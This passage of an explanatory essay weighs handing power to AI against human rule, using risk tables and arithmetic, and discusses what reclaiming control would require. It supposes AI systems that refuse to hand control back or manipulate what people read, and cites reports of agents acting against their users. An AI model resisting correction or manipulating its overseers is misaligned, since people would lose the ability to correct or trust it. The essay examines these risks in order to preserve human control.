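| Chance that people correct an error | Yearly chance of an error they cannot correct | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (permanent handover) | 0.5% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22% |
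| 90% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 0.5% |

A defender of handover could challenge the assumption that the risk stays at 0.5% a year. If most of the danger comes early, while the AI is new, the total is much smaller. A yearly risk that starts at 0.5% and halves every ten years adds up to about 10% over the century. But the yearly risk could also rise, for example if each AI designed its own successor.

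The more serious reply is that human rule is dangerous too. If people left to themselves had a 1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, the risk over a century would be 63%, so even a permanent handover to AI with a 39% risk would be safer. Bentham's Bulldog says it is not obvious why starting with humans in power, and perhaps passing it to AI later, is less risky than the reverse.

People can hand power to an AI later, but they may be unable to take it back once they have. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if human rule is more dangerous than AI rule. Suppose human rule carries a 1% risk of disaster each year and AI rule carries 0.5%, but ten years of testing would cut the AI's yearly risk to 0.1%. Handing over power now would carry a 39% risk of disaster over a hundred years. Waiting ten years would lower that to 17%, since the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.99¹⁰ ×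 0.999⁹⁰, or about 83%. Waiting would be a mistake if the testing taught people nothing, or if the next ten years were much more dangerous than assumed here.

### What taking power back requires

Bentham's Bulldog thinks an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. People would then have a legal right to resume control, but somebody would have to make the AIs comply. If AIs ran the army, the power stations and the courts, the process would work only if they chose to follow it. People would have to trust the AIs to keep a promise, as believers trust God to keep his covenant, but without the believers' assurance that God cannot lie.

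Experience with much weaker systems supports this worry. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines cases in which AI agents did things their users did not want. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the system they had been using, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police who entered an apartment. The paper also notes that an action can be undone only if the system kept whatever is needed to reverse it, such as a copy of a deleted file. Similarly, a society that hands over its farms can take them back only if some people still know how to grow food.

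*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control of the AI they use, argues that a contractual right to cancel is weak evidence that anyone could really cancel, because the alternatives may have disappeared by then. Someone must also have the authority to act on a well-founded complaint, since a panel that finds a fault can't correct it without influence over whoever controls the system. Rost adds that the institution with the power to override an AI must be able to use that power with the abilities it already has. For example, people would not control a superintelligence's off switch if they needed the superintelligence to tell them when to use it.

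People would also have to want to take decisions back. An AI that shaped what they read could persuade them that everything was going well, so they would need some sources of information it did not run. They could rehearse by taking back a region's power grid or courts for a month every few years while the AI was still behaving well. If the AI refused, they would find out as early as possible. A successful rehearsal would help people keep the skills they need, but it would not prove that the AI would comply when more was at stake.

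A country that kept spare engineers, judges and farmers so that it could take decisions back from the AI would be poorer than one that let the AI do everything, and it would be under constant pressure to cut the expense. Mowshowitz's objection applies here too, because a revocable handover is stable only if countries agree to keep paying for the means to revoke it.
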